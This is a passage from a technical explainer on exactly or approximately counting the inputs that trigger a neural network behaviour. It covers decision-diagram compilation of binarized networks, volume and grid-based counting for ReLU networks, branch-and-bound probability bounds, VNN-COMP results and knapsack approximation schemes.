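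Tang and colleagues consider an average over all inputs to have little practical meaning, so they average over images from the dataset instead. For each image, a solver finds the smallest number of changed pixels that alters the decision, which requires no counting. On images of 0 and 1, ten networks of the same design had averages from 1.83 to 7.87 pixels, so large differences in robustness also appear on real digits. The computation took between 53 minutes and two hours per network with their boosted diagrams, and more than ten hours with diagrams built from running totals. The circuits for the running-total diagrams had about 37,000 to 58,000 gates, compared with 1,600 to 5,000 for the boosted ones.

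### Why small filters help

Tang and colleagues modelled their design on Shi and colleagues' networks. The first layer applies a 3-by-3-pixel filter with a stride of two, meaning that the filter moves two pixels at a time. The second layer applies a 2-by-2 filter to the results, also with a stride of two, and a single neuron combines its outputs.

Suppose each layer has one filter and adds no padding around the image. The first layer has 7 by 7 neurons and the next has 3 by 3. The 2-by-2 filter stops before the last row and column of the first layer, so 13 of the 49 first-layer neurons have no effect. The other 36 read only a 13-by-13 area, so 87 of the 256 pixels don't affect the decision. A diagram skips these pixels, so every count is a multiple of 2⁸⁷.

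Each of the nine second-layer neurons depends on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and neighbouring patches share only one row or column. A diagram that reads the image from top to bottom has finished the first three patches after five rows. The rest of the computation depends only on the outputs of those three neurons and the 13 pixels of the fifth row, which the next patches also use. The diagram therefore needs at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 nodes at this point, although the 65 pixels read so far can be set in 2⁶⁵ ways. After nine rows, six neurons are finished and the limit is 2¹⁹, or 524,288. The diagram can be larger between these points, but each patch adds only a few pixels.

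Low weight precision also keeps the diagrams of individual neurons small, as the experiments with rounded weights showed. Precision matters less for a 3-by-3 filter, which has only 512 possible inputs, than for a neuron that takes all 256 pixels as input.

### BDD4BNN on all inputs

Zhang and colleagues tested BDD4BNN on twelve BNNs trained on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They resized the images to between 9 and 784 pixels and made every pixel black or white. Each compilation ran for at most eight hours on one core of a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory.

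They tried to compile the five smallest networks over all possible inputs:

| Input bits | Neurons in each hidden layer | Possible inputs | Test accuracy | Nodes in memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 512 | 12.23% | 288 | about 0 s |
| 16 | 32 | 65,536 | 28.63% | 18,864 | 0.78 s |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 65,536 | 25.14% | 17,636 | 28 s |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 27.12% | 152,830,875 | 3 hours |
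| 64 | 10 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 49.16% | – | over 8 hours |

The node counts include everything the diagram software held in memory, so the final diagrams may be smaller. Still, the two 16-bit networks needed more than one node for every four inputs, which is little better than a plain list of outputs. The 36-bit network had about 450 inputs per node. Trying all its inputs at a million a second would take 19 hours, so compilation saved time, but not by a large factor.

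These networks are also poor classifiers. None of the four that compiled reached 30 percent accuracy, and guessing among the ten digits would get about 10 percent. Shi and colleagues' networks are much more accurate and have far more inputs. Their local filters help because each reads only part of the image, whereas every first-layer neuron in BDD4BNN's networks reads all of it.

### BDD4BNN near a single image

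For the larger networks, Zhang and colleagues compiled only neighbourhoods. They chose ten test images, one of each digit, and increased r from 2 to 6. The table shows average times in seconds. A number in brackets is how many images made the tool run out of time or memory.

| Input bits | Neurons in each hidden layer | Test accuracy | r = 4 | r = 5 | r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 49.16% | 0.11 | 0.74 | 2.9 |
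| 100 | 50 | 73.25% | 109 | 2,293 | 17,811 (5) |
| 100 | 100 | 75.16% | 653 | 17,399 (1) | none (10) |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 71.1% | 45 | 1,147 | 12,491 (1) |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 77.37% | 1,429 | 17,039 (4) | none (10) |
| 100 | 50, 30, 30 | 80.63% | 101 | 1,910 | 20,484 (5) |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88.23% | 6.6 | 11.6 | 238 |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 86.95% | 16.9 | 403 | 11,058 (1) |

All 80 cases succeeded for each r up to 4, compared with 75 at r = 5 and 48 at r = 6. The last network has 200 hidden neurons in four internal blocks and is the largest that BDD4BNN handled.

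For the 100-bit networks, trying every input would probably have been faster in all these cases. A neighbourhood with r = 4 contains about 4.1 million images, which would take about four seconds at a million runs a second, whereas BDD4BNN took between 45 seconds and 24 minutes. With r = 6 there are 1.27 billion images, which would take about 21 minutes. BDD4BNN's average times for r = 6 were more than three hours, and it did not compile two of the networks for any image.

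Compilation is much faster than enumeration for the 784-bit networks. Each neighbourhood with r = 6 contains about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ images, and trying them all at the same speed would take ten years. BDD4BNN took four minutes on average for the network with 30 neurons in its first layer. It held about 2.9 million nodes in memory, or one for roughly every 100 million images.

### What the counts found

Most of the behaviours that Zhang and colleagues counted are common. One of the 100-bit networks misclassified an average of 36.73 percent of the images within four flips, or 1,501,691 images. A few thousand random samples would estimate such a share well.

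The counts for the 784-bit network with 30 first-layer neurons are more informative. For eight of the ten test images, the network misclassified none of the 3.2 × 10¹⁴ images that differ from the original by at most six pixels. Counting all distances up to six took between half a minute and about three hours per image. Showing by sampling, with 95 percent confidence, that the misclassification rate is at most one in 3.2 × 10¹⁴ would take nearly 10¹⁵ runs without a failure, or 30 years at a million runs a second. The other two test images were a 5, which the network misclassified with no pixels changed, and a 1, which changing a single pixel could make it misclassify.

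BDD4BNN also found a rare behaviour. The 100-bit network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons misclassified no image within two flips of the test image of a 0. It misclassified some of the 166,751 images within three flips, but too few to be visible in Zhang and colleagues' chart of the results.

Because the tool builds a separate diagram for each digit, it also counts each kind of mistake. The 784-bit network with 30 first-layer neurons misread images within two pixel flips of the image of a 1 only as a 2, and misread those near the image of a 5 only as a 3. For the 200-neuron network, Zhang and colleagues found which pixels have the same value in all the inputs that produce a given wrong answer. They also let the top row of 28 pixels vary freely and found small sets of pixel values that guarantee a particular wrong answer, whatever the rest of that row contains.

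### Comparison with an approximate counter

Zhang and colleagues compared BDD4BNN with NPAQ, Baluta and colleagues' approximate counter, on four networks, ten images and distances of 2 to 4. BDD4BNN solved all 120 cases, while NPAQ ran out of time on five. On the other 115, BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster.

The exact method's lead over approximate counting shrank on the 100-bit networks as the neighbourhoods grew. On the one with 100 hidden neurons, it fell from 416 times faster at r = 2 to 5 times at r = 4. On the 784-bit network, the lead grew from 693 to 1,250 times. The exact method was faster where the diagrams stayed small, but it has no general speed advantage over approximate counting.

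The exact counts also provided a rare check on the approximate ones. NPAQ's settings guaranteed an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80 percent of the time. Its estimates were that close in 89 of the 115 cases it finished, or 77 percent. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is below 80 percent, but it does not contradict the guarantee, because a counter that succeeds with probability 0.8 would fairly often succeed in 89 or fewer of 115 cases.

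One of the exact averages looks doubtful. For the 100-bit network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, the reported share of misclassified images jumps from 26 percent at r = 3 to 97 percent at r = 4. No other network shows a comparable jump, and NPAQ's estimates for this one rise only from 31 to 32 percent. Counting on a compiled form is exact, but software or reporting errors can still make a published figure wrong.

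### No larger exact counts since

*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) extends the same group's tool. The new version, BNNQuanalyst, can use several processor cores at once, and its tests include Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Parallel diagram operations and parallel compilation of single blocks made large cases much faster, but parallel construction of the whole network did not. The largest networks still had 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and four internal blocks.

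Exact counting does not appear to have reached larger networks since then. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe existing logic-based methods for BNNs as limited to toy-sized networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers. They attribute this partly to the size of the formulas, which can reach millions of variables and clauses for a few hundred neurons. Their own counter is approximate. Solvers that handle a BNN's constraints directly can work with thousands of neurons when they only need to determine whether a failure exists.

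### Width matters more than depth

BDD4BNN's two 784-bit networks differ only in the size of their first hidden layer, 30 neurons in one and 50 in the other. With r = 6, the wider network took 46 times as long on average, and one of its ten cases failed. On 100-bit images, doubling a single hidden layer from 50 to 100 neurons made compilation six times slower at r = 4. Adding layers had no such effect, and the network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons compiled in less than half the time of the one with a single layer of 50.

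These results agree with the earlier bound of (n + 1)ᵐ nodes per level for n inputs and m first-layer neurons. For any fixed m, exact counting therefore takes polynomial time no matter how many layers follow, as long as running the network on one input also takes polynomial time. Limiting the depth does not guarantee polynomial time, because counting is #P-complete even with one hidden layer.

The bound can't explain why networks with 784 inputs were easier than networks with 100. The likely reason is that most of their first-layer neurons have the same output for every image in the neighbourhood. Changing r pixels changes the number of inputs that agree with a neuron's weights by at most r, so if that number is more than r away from the threshold, the neuron's output can't change and can be treated as a constant.

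To roughly estimate the size of this effect, suppose the weights are random and each neuron's threshold is half its number of inputs. With 784 inputs, the number of inputs that agree with their weights has a standard deviation of 14, and about a third of neurons have a count within six of the threshold. With 100 inputs, the standard deviation is 5, and about three quarters do.

| Input bits | First-layer neurons | Neurons that can change within six flips (estimate) | Failed cases at r = 6 |
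|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 9 | 0 of 10 |
| 784 | 30 | 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 784 | 50 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 38 | 11 of 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 77 | 20 of 20 |

The failures closely match the estimated number of changeable neurons, though the estimates may be far off because trained weights are not random. A larger r would let more neurons change, and over the whole input space a neuron can be dropped this way only if its output is constant. BDD4BNN's success with 784 inputs therefore doesn't suggest that it could compile such a network for all images.

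### Treewidth and tensor trains

Both kinds of small network have low treewidth. In a graph that connects each neuron to its inputs, a fully connected layer has treewidth equal to the number of inputs or the number of neurons, whichever is smaller. A fully connected layer with five neurons therefore has treewidth of at most 5, even if its input has thousands of pixels. Small filters with large strides also keep the treewidth low, because each region of the image shares few pixels with the next. De Colnet and colleagues' compilation results apply to layers of this kind.

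Ordered diagrams can also be represented with matrices. If a diagram has at most w nodes at each level, two w by w matrices can describe each input bit, one recording where the edges for 0 lead and the other where the edges for 1 lead. Multiplying the matrices that match an input's bits gives the network's output for that input. Averaging the two matrices for each bit and multiplying the averages gives the rate, in a number of steps proportional to nw².

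A tensor train has the same form but may contain any numbers, including fractions and negative ones. This sometimes makes it much narrower than a diagram. One example is a function that reads eight data bits followed by three address bits, and outputs the data bit at that address. After the data bits, an OBDD needs a different node for each of their 256 settings. A tensor train needs a width of only 8, because the output is a sum of eight terms, one for each data bit. Each term is the data bit multiplied by 1 if the address selects it and by 0 otherwise.

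The diagram's width at a given point is the number of different rows in a table of the network's outputs. The table has a row for each setting of the bits already read and a column for each setting of the rest. The tensor train's width is the table's rank, which is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be made by scaling and adding. The rank is never larger than the number of different rows, so the limit of (n + 1)ᵐ holds for tensor trains too. But tensor trains can't be narrow for every network, since they, like the diagrams, allow fast counting with some inputs fixed.

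### Networks designed for compilation

One can train a network in a form that suits logical analysis, rather than compile it after ordinary training. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* examines how design choices in BNNs affect the speed of logical solvers, and proposes changes to the architecture and training procedure. A related approach makes the network sparse, with most weights set to 0, so each neuron depends on few inputs. This shrinks each neuron's diagram and can lower the network's treewidth.

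Differentiable logic-gate networks have no weighted sums in their hidden layers. Each unit takes two bits and computes one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of them. During training, a unit outputs a weighted mixture of all 16, so the usual training methods can adjust the weights gradually. After training, each unit keeps only the function with the largest weight, so the hidden layers become a logical circuit with no real-valued weights to round.

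Such a network usually has a group of final gates for each class and chooses the class with the most gates that output 1. Choosing the class this way makes exact counting #P-complete even with only one layer of gates. A formula with m clauses of two variables each, without negations, can be encoded by giving class A one OR gate for each clause and class B m gates that ignore their inputs, of which m − 1 always output 1 and one always outputs 0. Class A then wins exactly when all m of its gates output 1, so the number of inputs assigned to A is the number of solutions to the formula.

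Truth-table networks restrict each filter to a small number of input bits, so a program can run the filter on every possible input and list the results. A filter that reads nine bits has a table of 512 rows, which standard tools can turn into a short formula. The arithmetic inside the filter can be arbitrarily complicated, because the count uses only the table. As in Shi and colleagues' networks, the remaining difficulty is the overlap between filters. If nine filters each read 25 pixels and share none, a program can count the inputs for each pattern of their outputs by listing nine separate tables and multiplying the counts from each. If the filters share many pixels, the tables are just as easy to list, but the diagram that combines them may be exponentially large.

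## What changes when inputs are continuous and units are ReLU?

Many networks take measurements such as distances, speeds and angles as inputs instead of bits. If an input can be any real number in a range, the trigger set usually has infinitely many members, so we measure its size by volume instead of by counting. Dividing this volume by the volume of the whole input region gives the rate under the uniform distribution. The definition of the rate doesn't change for other distributions.

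Unlike with bit strings, a behaviour can occur on some continuous inputs and still have a rate of exactly 0, because a single point has no volume.

### Pieces on which the network is linear

A ReLU unit is on when its output is positive and off when its output is 0. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, apart from a constant. For example, take a network with one input x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

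h₁ = relu(x − 0.2)

h₂ = relu(x − 0.6)

y = h₁ − 3h₂

Suppose the behaviour in question is y ≥ 0.2. The two units switch on at 0.2 and 0.6, which divides the range of x into three pieces:

| Range of x | Units that are on | y | Part where y ≥ 0.2 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | h₁ | x − 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 to 1 | both | 1.6 − 2x | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.1 |

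The rate is the sum of the lengths, 0.3, with no approximation.

With more inputs, the pieces are polytopes, which are regions with flat faces. If the behaviour is a linear condition, such as one output exceeding another, the inputs that trigger it within each piece form a smaller polytope. The exact rate is the total volume of these smaller polytopes divided by the volume of the input region.

One difficulty is the number of pieces. In a space with d dimensions, m flat cuts produce at most C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) pieces, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m cuts. Each further layer can cut every existing piece in the same way, so the limits for the layers multiply. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLU units, so the limit is about 2.4 million pieces for one layer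 and 1.8 × 10³⁸ for all six. The true number may be far smaller but can still be too large to list.

The other difficulty is finding the volume of even one piece. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing a polytope's volume exactly is #P-hard, even if the polytope is just a cube with one flat cut through it. For positive weights a₁, …, aₙ, the part of the unit cube where a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b has the volume

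Σ (−1)^|S| (b − a(S))ⁿ / (n! a₁a₂⋯aₙ).

The sum runs over every subset S of the weights whose total a(S) is at most b. With two weights of 1 and b = 1.5, the volume is (1.5² − 0.5² − 0.5²)/2 = 0.875. There can be exponentially many such subsets. They are the solutions of the same knapsack problem that makes it hard to count the binary inputs that trigger a single threshold neuron.

Both difficulties depend mainly on the number of inputs. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the exact computation takes time polynomial in the width of the layers. For networks with binary inputs and small whole-number weights, the condition for polynomial time was a fixed number of first-layer neurons.

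### Counting on a grid

Computers store real numbers with a limited number of digits, so another option is to treat the inputs as points on a fine grid and count those. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the task this way. Given a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its output that describes a violation, the problem is to count the inputs that satisfy both conditions. The violation rate is this count divided by the number of inputs that satisfy the first condition. In the paper's small example with two inputs between 0 and 1, a grid with two decimal digits has 10,201 points, of which 8,951 (87.7 percent) are violations. The paper works with the original network because converting it to a BNN generally changes which inputs are violations.

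The problem is #P-complete, and the proof builds on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues for the yes-or-no version. Like the construction by Barceló and colleagues, it turns a formula into a ReLU network. A clause on the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), and the network outputs the sum of the clause values. This output equals the number of clauses exactly when they all hold, so each solution of the formula corresponds to one violation.

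This correspondence holds only if every input is 0 or 1. If fractions were allowed, setting two of a clause's values to 0.5 would also satisfy it. The proof therefore applies to counting points. The hardness of computing volumes follows instead from Dyer and Frieze's theorem.

Marzari and colleagues' exact method uses an ordinary yes-or-no verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any violations and whether it contains any non-violations. A box with no violations has a violation rate of 0, and a box with only violations has a rate of 1. If a box contains both, the method splits it in half and repeats both checks on each half. Finally, it adds up the sizes of the boxes with a rate of 1.

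On three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, this took between 196 and 234 minutes and gave rates of 20.78, 55.22 and 68.05 percent. With five or ten inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. Trying every point would have been much faster for the two-input networks. At three decimal digits, the resolution Marzari and colleagues chose for their main experiments, the grid has about a million points, and a computer can run networks this small on all of them in seconds. With five inputs, a grid at the same resolution has about 10¹⁵ points.

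### A random part of the input space

Their approximate method, CountingProVe, counts violations in one small box and scales the result up. Each run has three steps:

1. Sample violations in the current box and cut the box at their median along one dimension, so that each side contains about half of them.
2. Flip a coin to choose one side, and discard the other.
3. After s cuts, count the violations in the remaining box exactly and multiply by 2ˢ. Then multiply by 2^(−β), where β is a small safety margin.

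Every violation survives s coin flips with probability 1/2ˢ, so before the safety margin is applied, the scaled count is correct on average, even if the cuts are badly placed. The margin lowers this average to 2^(−β) times the true count. By Markov's inequality, a single run exceeds the true count with probability at most 2^(−β). The method keeps the lowest result of t runs, which is too high only if every run is, so it fails with probability at most 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, for a failure probability of at most 0.8 percent. Applying the same procedure to the non-violating inputs and subtracting the result from 1 gives an upper limit on the violation rate. Since either limit can fail, both hold together with probability at least 98.4 percent.

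For the two-input network with a rate of 55.22 percent, the method gave an interval from 54.13 to 57.5 percent in 34 minutes. It took about two hours with five inputs and five hours with ten. On ACAS Xu, the intervals were 2.83 percentage points wide on average and took about four hours each to compute.

The upper limit is of little use for rare behaviours. If the true rate is 0, the safety margin alone lowers the estimated share of safe inputs to about 98.6 percent, even with perfectly balanced cuts, so the upper limit on the violation rate is about 1.4 percent. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁹ with the same confidence would require a β of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, and therefore nearly five billion runs. Plain sampling needs about three billion samples with no violations for a similar limit at 95 percent confidence, and each sample takes far less computation than a run.

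One ACAS Xu network in the tests never violated the chosen property. A yes-or-no verifier proved this in 74 seconds, while CountingProVe took 245 minutes to bound the violation rate between 0 and 2.54 percent.

### Limits that close in on the rate

Branch and bound, the standard framework for yes-or-no verification, can also give limits on a probability that are certain to hold. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, present an algorithm of this kind. The basic procedure is as follows:

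1. Start with one box that covers the input region.
2. Compute guaranteed limits on the network's output over the box.
3. If these limits prove that every input in the box triggers the behaviour, add the box's probability to the lower limit on the rate.
4. If they prove that no input in the box triggers it, subtract the box's probability from the upper limit, which starts at 1.
5. If they prove neither, split the box and return to step 2 with each part.

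The limits always differ by the total probability of the undecided boxes, and they still hold if the user stops early. Boxes are convenient because their probabilities are easy to compute when the inputs are independent. A box's probability is then the product of one probability per input, for Gaussian inputs as well as uniform ones.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to carry out step 2. It computes the lowest and highest possible value of each unit from those of the layer before. For the network with two ReLU units, the limits close in on the true rate of 0.3 like this:

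| Width of the smallest boxes | Undecided boxes | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1/16 | 3 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 1/32 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.34375 |

Some boxes stay undecided longer than necessary. Between x = 0.75 and x = 1, the output falls from 0.1 to −0.4, so no input there triggers the behaviour. But interval arithmetic combines the highest value of h₁ with the lowest value of h₂, although no single x produces both, so it shows only that y lies between −0.65 and 0.35. CROWN, a more precise method, bounds the output by linear functions of the inputs. Since both units are on throughout this box, CROWN would find the true range and rule the box out immediately.

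Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use splitting and interval arithmetic to map the unsafe inputs of agents for grid-world and robot-navigation tasks. They found that these inputs can be concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to reach. The boxes show the location and size of these regions.

With one input, the number of undecided boxes stays at three, and each round of splitting halves the gap. With d inputs, the boundary of the trigger set has d − 1 dimensions, so halving the sides of the boxes still halves the gap but multiplies the number of boxes that touch the boundary by about 2^(d−1). This factor is 16 for five inputs, 256 for nine, and about 10²³⁵ for a 784-pixel image.

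### Why a tree of boxes is larger than a diagram

Repeated splitting produces a tree whose leaves are non-overlapping boxes. Like a decision diagram, the tree divides the inputs into parts whose probabilities add up to the rate, but it has no shared nodes, so every box needs its own branch.

Suppose a behaviour occurs when an odd number of 32 inputs, each between 0 and 1, exceed ½. A diagram that tests each input against ½ needs only 63 nodes, like the earlier one for images with an odd number of black pixels. In the tree, a box that extends across ½ in any direction contains both inputs that trigger the behaviour and inputs that don't, so separating them takes at least 2³² (about 4.3 billion) boxes.

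A small ReLU network can compute this behaviour. The expression |a + b| − |a − b| has the same sign as ab, and each absolute value takes two ReLU units. The network subtracts ½ from each input, then applies this expression to pairs of inputs, to pairs of the results, and so on until one number remains. This takes 124 units in five layers. If no input equals ½, the final output is negative exactly when an odd number of inputs exceed ½.

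In this example, the only thing that matters about an input is whether it exceeds ½, so different settings are easy to merge. In a typical ReLU network, the exact values also matter. The diagrams for binary inputs stay small by merging settings that lead to the same running totals, but different settings of real-valued inputs rarely lead to the same totals.

### How narrow the intervals are

The best recent tools choose carefully where to split. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, always work on the undecided box with the highest probability. They run the network on random inputs from that box and keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. A regression tree, which predicts a number by repeated splits, then divides the box roughly along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.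 CROWN checks each part. The random inputs only affect where the cuts go, so the final bounds are still certain.

Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar, a 2023 tool that lists the linear pieces of a ReLU network. In all the tests, the inputs followed Gaussian distributions:

| Networks | Inputs | Hidden units | Method | Gap between the limits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (nine networks) | 5 | 300 | Li and colleagues | 0.015 to 0.076 | 47 to 386 s |
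| ACAS Xu (nine networks) | 5 | 300 | ProbStar | 0.046 to 0.120 | 145 to 747 s |
| Rocket landing (four cases) | 9 | 100 | Li and colleagues | 0.079 to 0.652 | 13 to 34 s |
| Rocket landing (four cases) | 9 | 100 | ProbStar | 0.357 to 0.832 | 117 to 225 s |

The new method was faster than ProbStar when it ran on a GPU and ProbStar ran on CPU cores, and it was still faster when neither used parallel computing. A basic version of branch and bound, which always halves the longest side of a box, did not finish within two hours on any of the nine ACAS Xu networks.

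These gaps are wide for a study of rare failures. In the best ACAS Xu case, the failure rate lies between about 0 and 1.5 percent. Sampling 10,000 inputs would determine a rate near 1 percent to within about 0.2 percentage points, although only with 95 percent confidence. In the worst ACAS Xu case, the undecided boxes have a total probability of 7.6 percent. The method stopped splitting boxes with a probability below 10⁻⁵, so at least 7,600 of them remained. The method could prove an upper limit of 10⁻⁹ on the failure rate only if the total probability of the undecided boxes fell below 10⁻⁹.

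All these calculations also assume a known input distribution, including how the inputs depend on one another. Suppose two sensors each give a false reading with probability 0.01, and the network fails exactly when both readings are false. If the sensors are independent, the failure rate is 0.0001, but without that assumption it can be anything from 0 to 0.01.

*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) shows how to compute bounds that account for uncertainty about the input distribution. An interval belief structure divides one input's range into intervals and gives each a lowest and a highest possible probability. An imprecise copula limits how the inputs may depend on one another. The algorithm carries both through the network layer by layer, and the resulting bounds hold for every input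 distribution that fits both descriptions.

The computation grows exponentially. A weighted sum of five inputs with ten intervals each has 100,000 intervals, one for each combination, and the next layer combines the intervals of all the units before it. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues expect that practical use may require merging intervals during the computation. They have not yet implemented the method, so it has no measured network sizes or gaps to compare with those of the other methods.

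### What yes-or-no verification can handle

Yes-or-no verifiers work on far larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earns 10 points for proving that a property holds or for finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The contest awards no points for a count or a probability, so it does not test counting.

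The networks range from a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and thousands of inputs account for 400 of the main-track cases. The tool must have settled about 190 of these even if all its failures were among them.

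Larger tests on a single kind of task show similar performance. To prepare a new set of problems, one contributor ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 images for each. For every image, the tool had to determine whether small changes to the pixels could alter the classification. It settled 95 percent of the 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each. The networks were trained with a method designed to make such proofs easier, and each case covers only a small neighbourhood of one image.

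Part of the difference in scale comes from how the tools split the input region. With thousands of inputs, halving one input's range at a time achieves little, so leading verifiers often split on whether a hidden unit is on or off. The resulting pieces have slanted faces, and their volumes are hard to compute. A yes-or-no verifier only has to prove that each piece is safe, but finding a probability also requires the volumes.

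One set of problems in the competition consists of 100 networks built from logical formulas, half of which have solutions. Two extra hidden units per variable ensure that only inputs of exactly 0 or 1 count as solutions, so every trigger is an isolated point. The trigger set therefore has volume 0 for all 100 networks, and computing that volume doesn't show whether a trigger exists.

Rounding errors also limit how useful an exact volume is in practice. The theory treats a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input very close to the boundary can be a violation or not depending on the software that runs the network, so they fixed one software version for checking counterexamples. If a behaviour is so rare that all its triggering inputs lie within rounding error of the boundary, the exact volume for the ideal network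 may be a poor guide to the program in use.

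## Can approximate counting do the job instead?

For many purposes, a close estimate is enough. A tester who learns that a network fails on about 5,000 of its possible inputs rarely needs to know whether the exact number is 4,900 or 5,100. Whether the estimate is easy to compute depends on the kind of error the tester can accept and how many layers the network has.

### Additive and multiplicative error

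An estimate has an additive error of at most ε if it differs from the true rate by no more than ε. Sampling achieves this for any network. With 10,000 random inputs, the estimate is within 0.01 of the true rate with 95 percent confidence, whatever the rate is. But if the true rate is 10⁻⁹, estimates of 0 and 0.009 both satisfy this guarantee.

An estimate has a multiplicative error of at most ε if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the true value. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ and an ε of 0.1, it must lie between 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. Estimating the rate of a rare behaviour requires this kind of accuracy. An additive method can provide it only if its error is well below the rate, which is as low as 2⁻ⁿ when just one of the n-bit inputs triggers the behaviour.

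A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) is an algorithm that takes a counting problem and any ε above 0, and returns the count within a factor of 1 ± ε. Its running time must be polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε. A randomised scheme only has to be this accurate with a fixed probability above one half, such as ¾. Taking the median of enough runs makes the chance of a result outside this range as small as needed.

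### A scheme for one neuron

A single threshold neuron has such an approximation scheme, even though exactly counting the inputs that make it fire is #P-complete. Barceló and colleagues obtain the scheme by treating the count as a knapsack problem.

Converting a knapsack estimate into an estimate for the neuron needs care. The hardness proof described earlier computes the neuron's count by subtracting a knapsack count from 2ⁿ, and subtraction can make a small relative error much larger. The 30-bit alarm has one trigger, so the number to subtract is 2³⁰ − 1. A 1 percent error in that number is about 10.7 million inputs.

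Barceló and colleagues avoid the subtraction by measuring how far the sum can fall below its maximum. With weights of 3, 5 and 6 and a threshold of 9, the maximum is 14, so the neuron fires if the weights that are switched off add up to at most 5. The empty subset, 3 alone and 5 alone meet this condition, so the knapsack count is three, which is also the number of triggers.

Gopalan, Klivans and Meka (2010), in *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs*, start from the exact OBDD for the knapsack condition, which has a node for every possible running total. A larger running total leaves less room under the limit, so within each layer a node's rate never rises as the total grows. Neighbouring nodes often have nearly equal rates, and the method merges those that do.

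As the total increases, a new group begins whenever the rate has fallen by a factor of 1 + δ since the current group's first total. All edges into a group lead to its smallest total. Totals that already exceed the limit form a separate group with a rate of 0. With k bits left to read, any other rate is at least 2⁻ᵏ, so for small δ a layer needs about 0.7k/δ groups, however long the weights are.

Computing a node's exact rate is another knapsack problem, so the method works backwards from the last layer. By the time it reaches a layer, it has already merged the next one, and each node's rate is the average of two known numbers. A binary search finds where each new group begins, so the method doesn't have to visit every total.

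For example, take the weights 5, 9, 6 and 10 and a limit of 15, which 9 of the 16 subsets satisfy. Suppose a new group begins only when the rate has at least halved, which is a very coarse setting. The layer after three bits needs no merging that changes a rate. The layer after two bits looks like this:

| Running total | Rate before merging | Rate after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ¾ | ¾ |
| 5 | ¾ | ¾ |
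| 9 | ½ | ¾ |
| 14 | ¼ | ¼ |

This merger raises the count from 9 to 10. In the previous layer, the totals 0 and 5 now have rates of ¾ and ½, so they merge too. The final count is 12.

Merging always moves an edge to a smaller total, so it can raise the count but never lower it. Each layer raises the count by a factor of at most 1 + δ, so n layers raise it by at most (1 + δ)ⁿ. The method is deterministic, and choosing δ close to ε/n keeps the result between the true count and 1 + ε times the true count. For 784 inputs and an ε of 0.1, no layer needs more than about 4.5 million nodes, compared with a general limit of about 2³⁹² for the exact diagram.

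Daniel Štefankovič, Santosh Vempala and Eric Vigoda independently found a scheme based on dynamic programming, in *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010). Both original methods take time roughly proportional to n³/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. *A Faster FPTAS for #Knapsack* (2018) reduced this to n^2.5/ε^1.5, and *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (2026) to n^2.4/ε^1.4.

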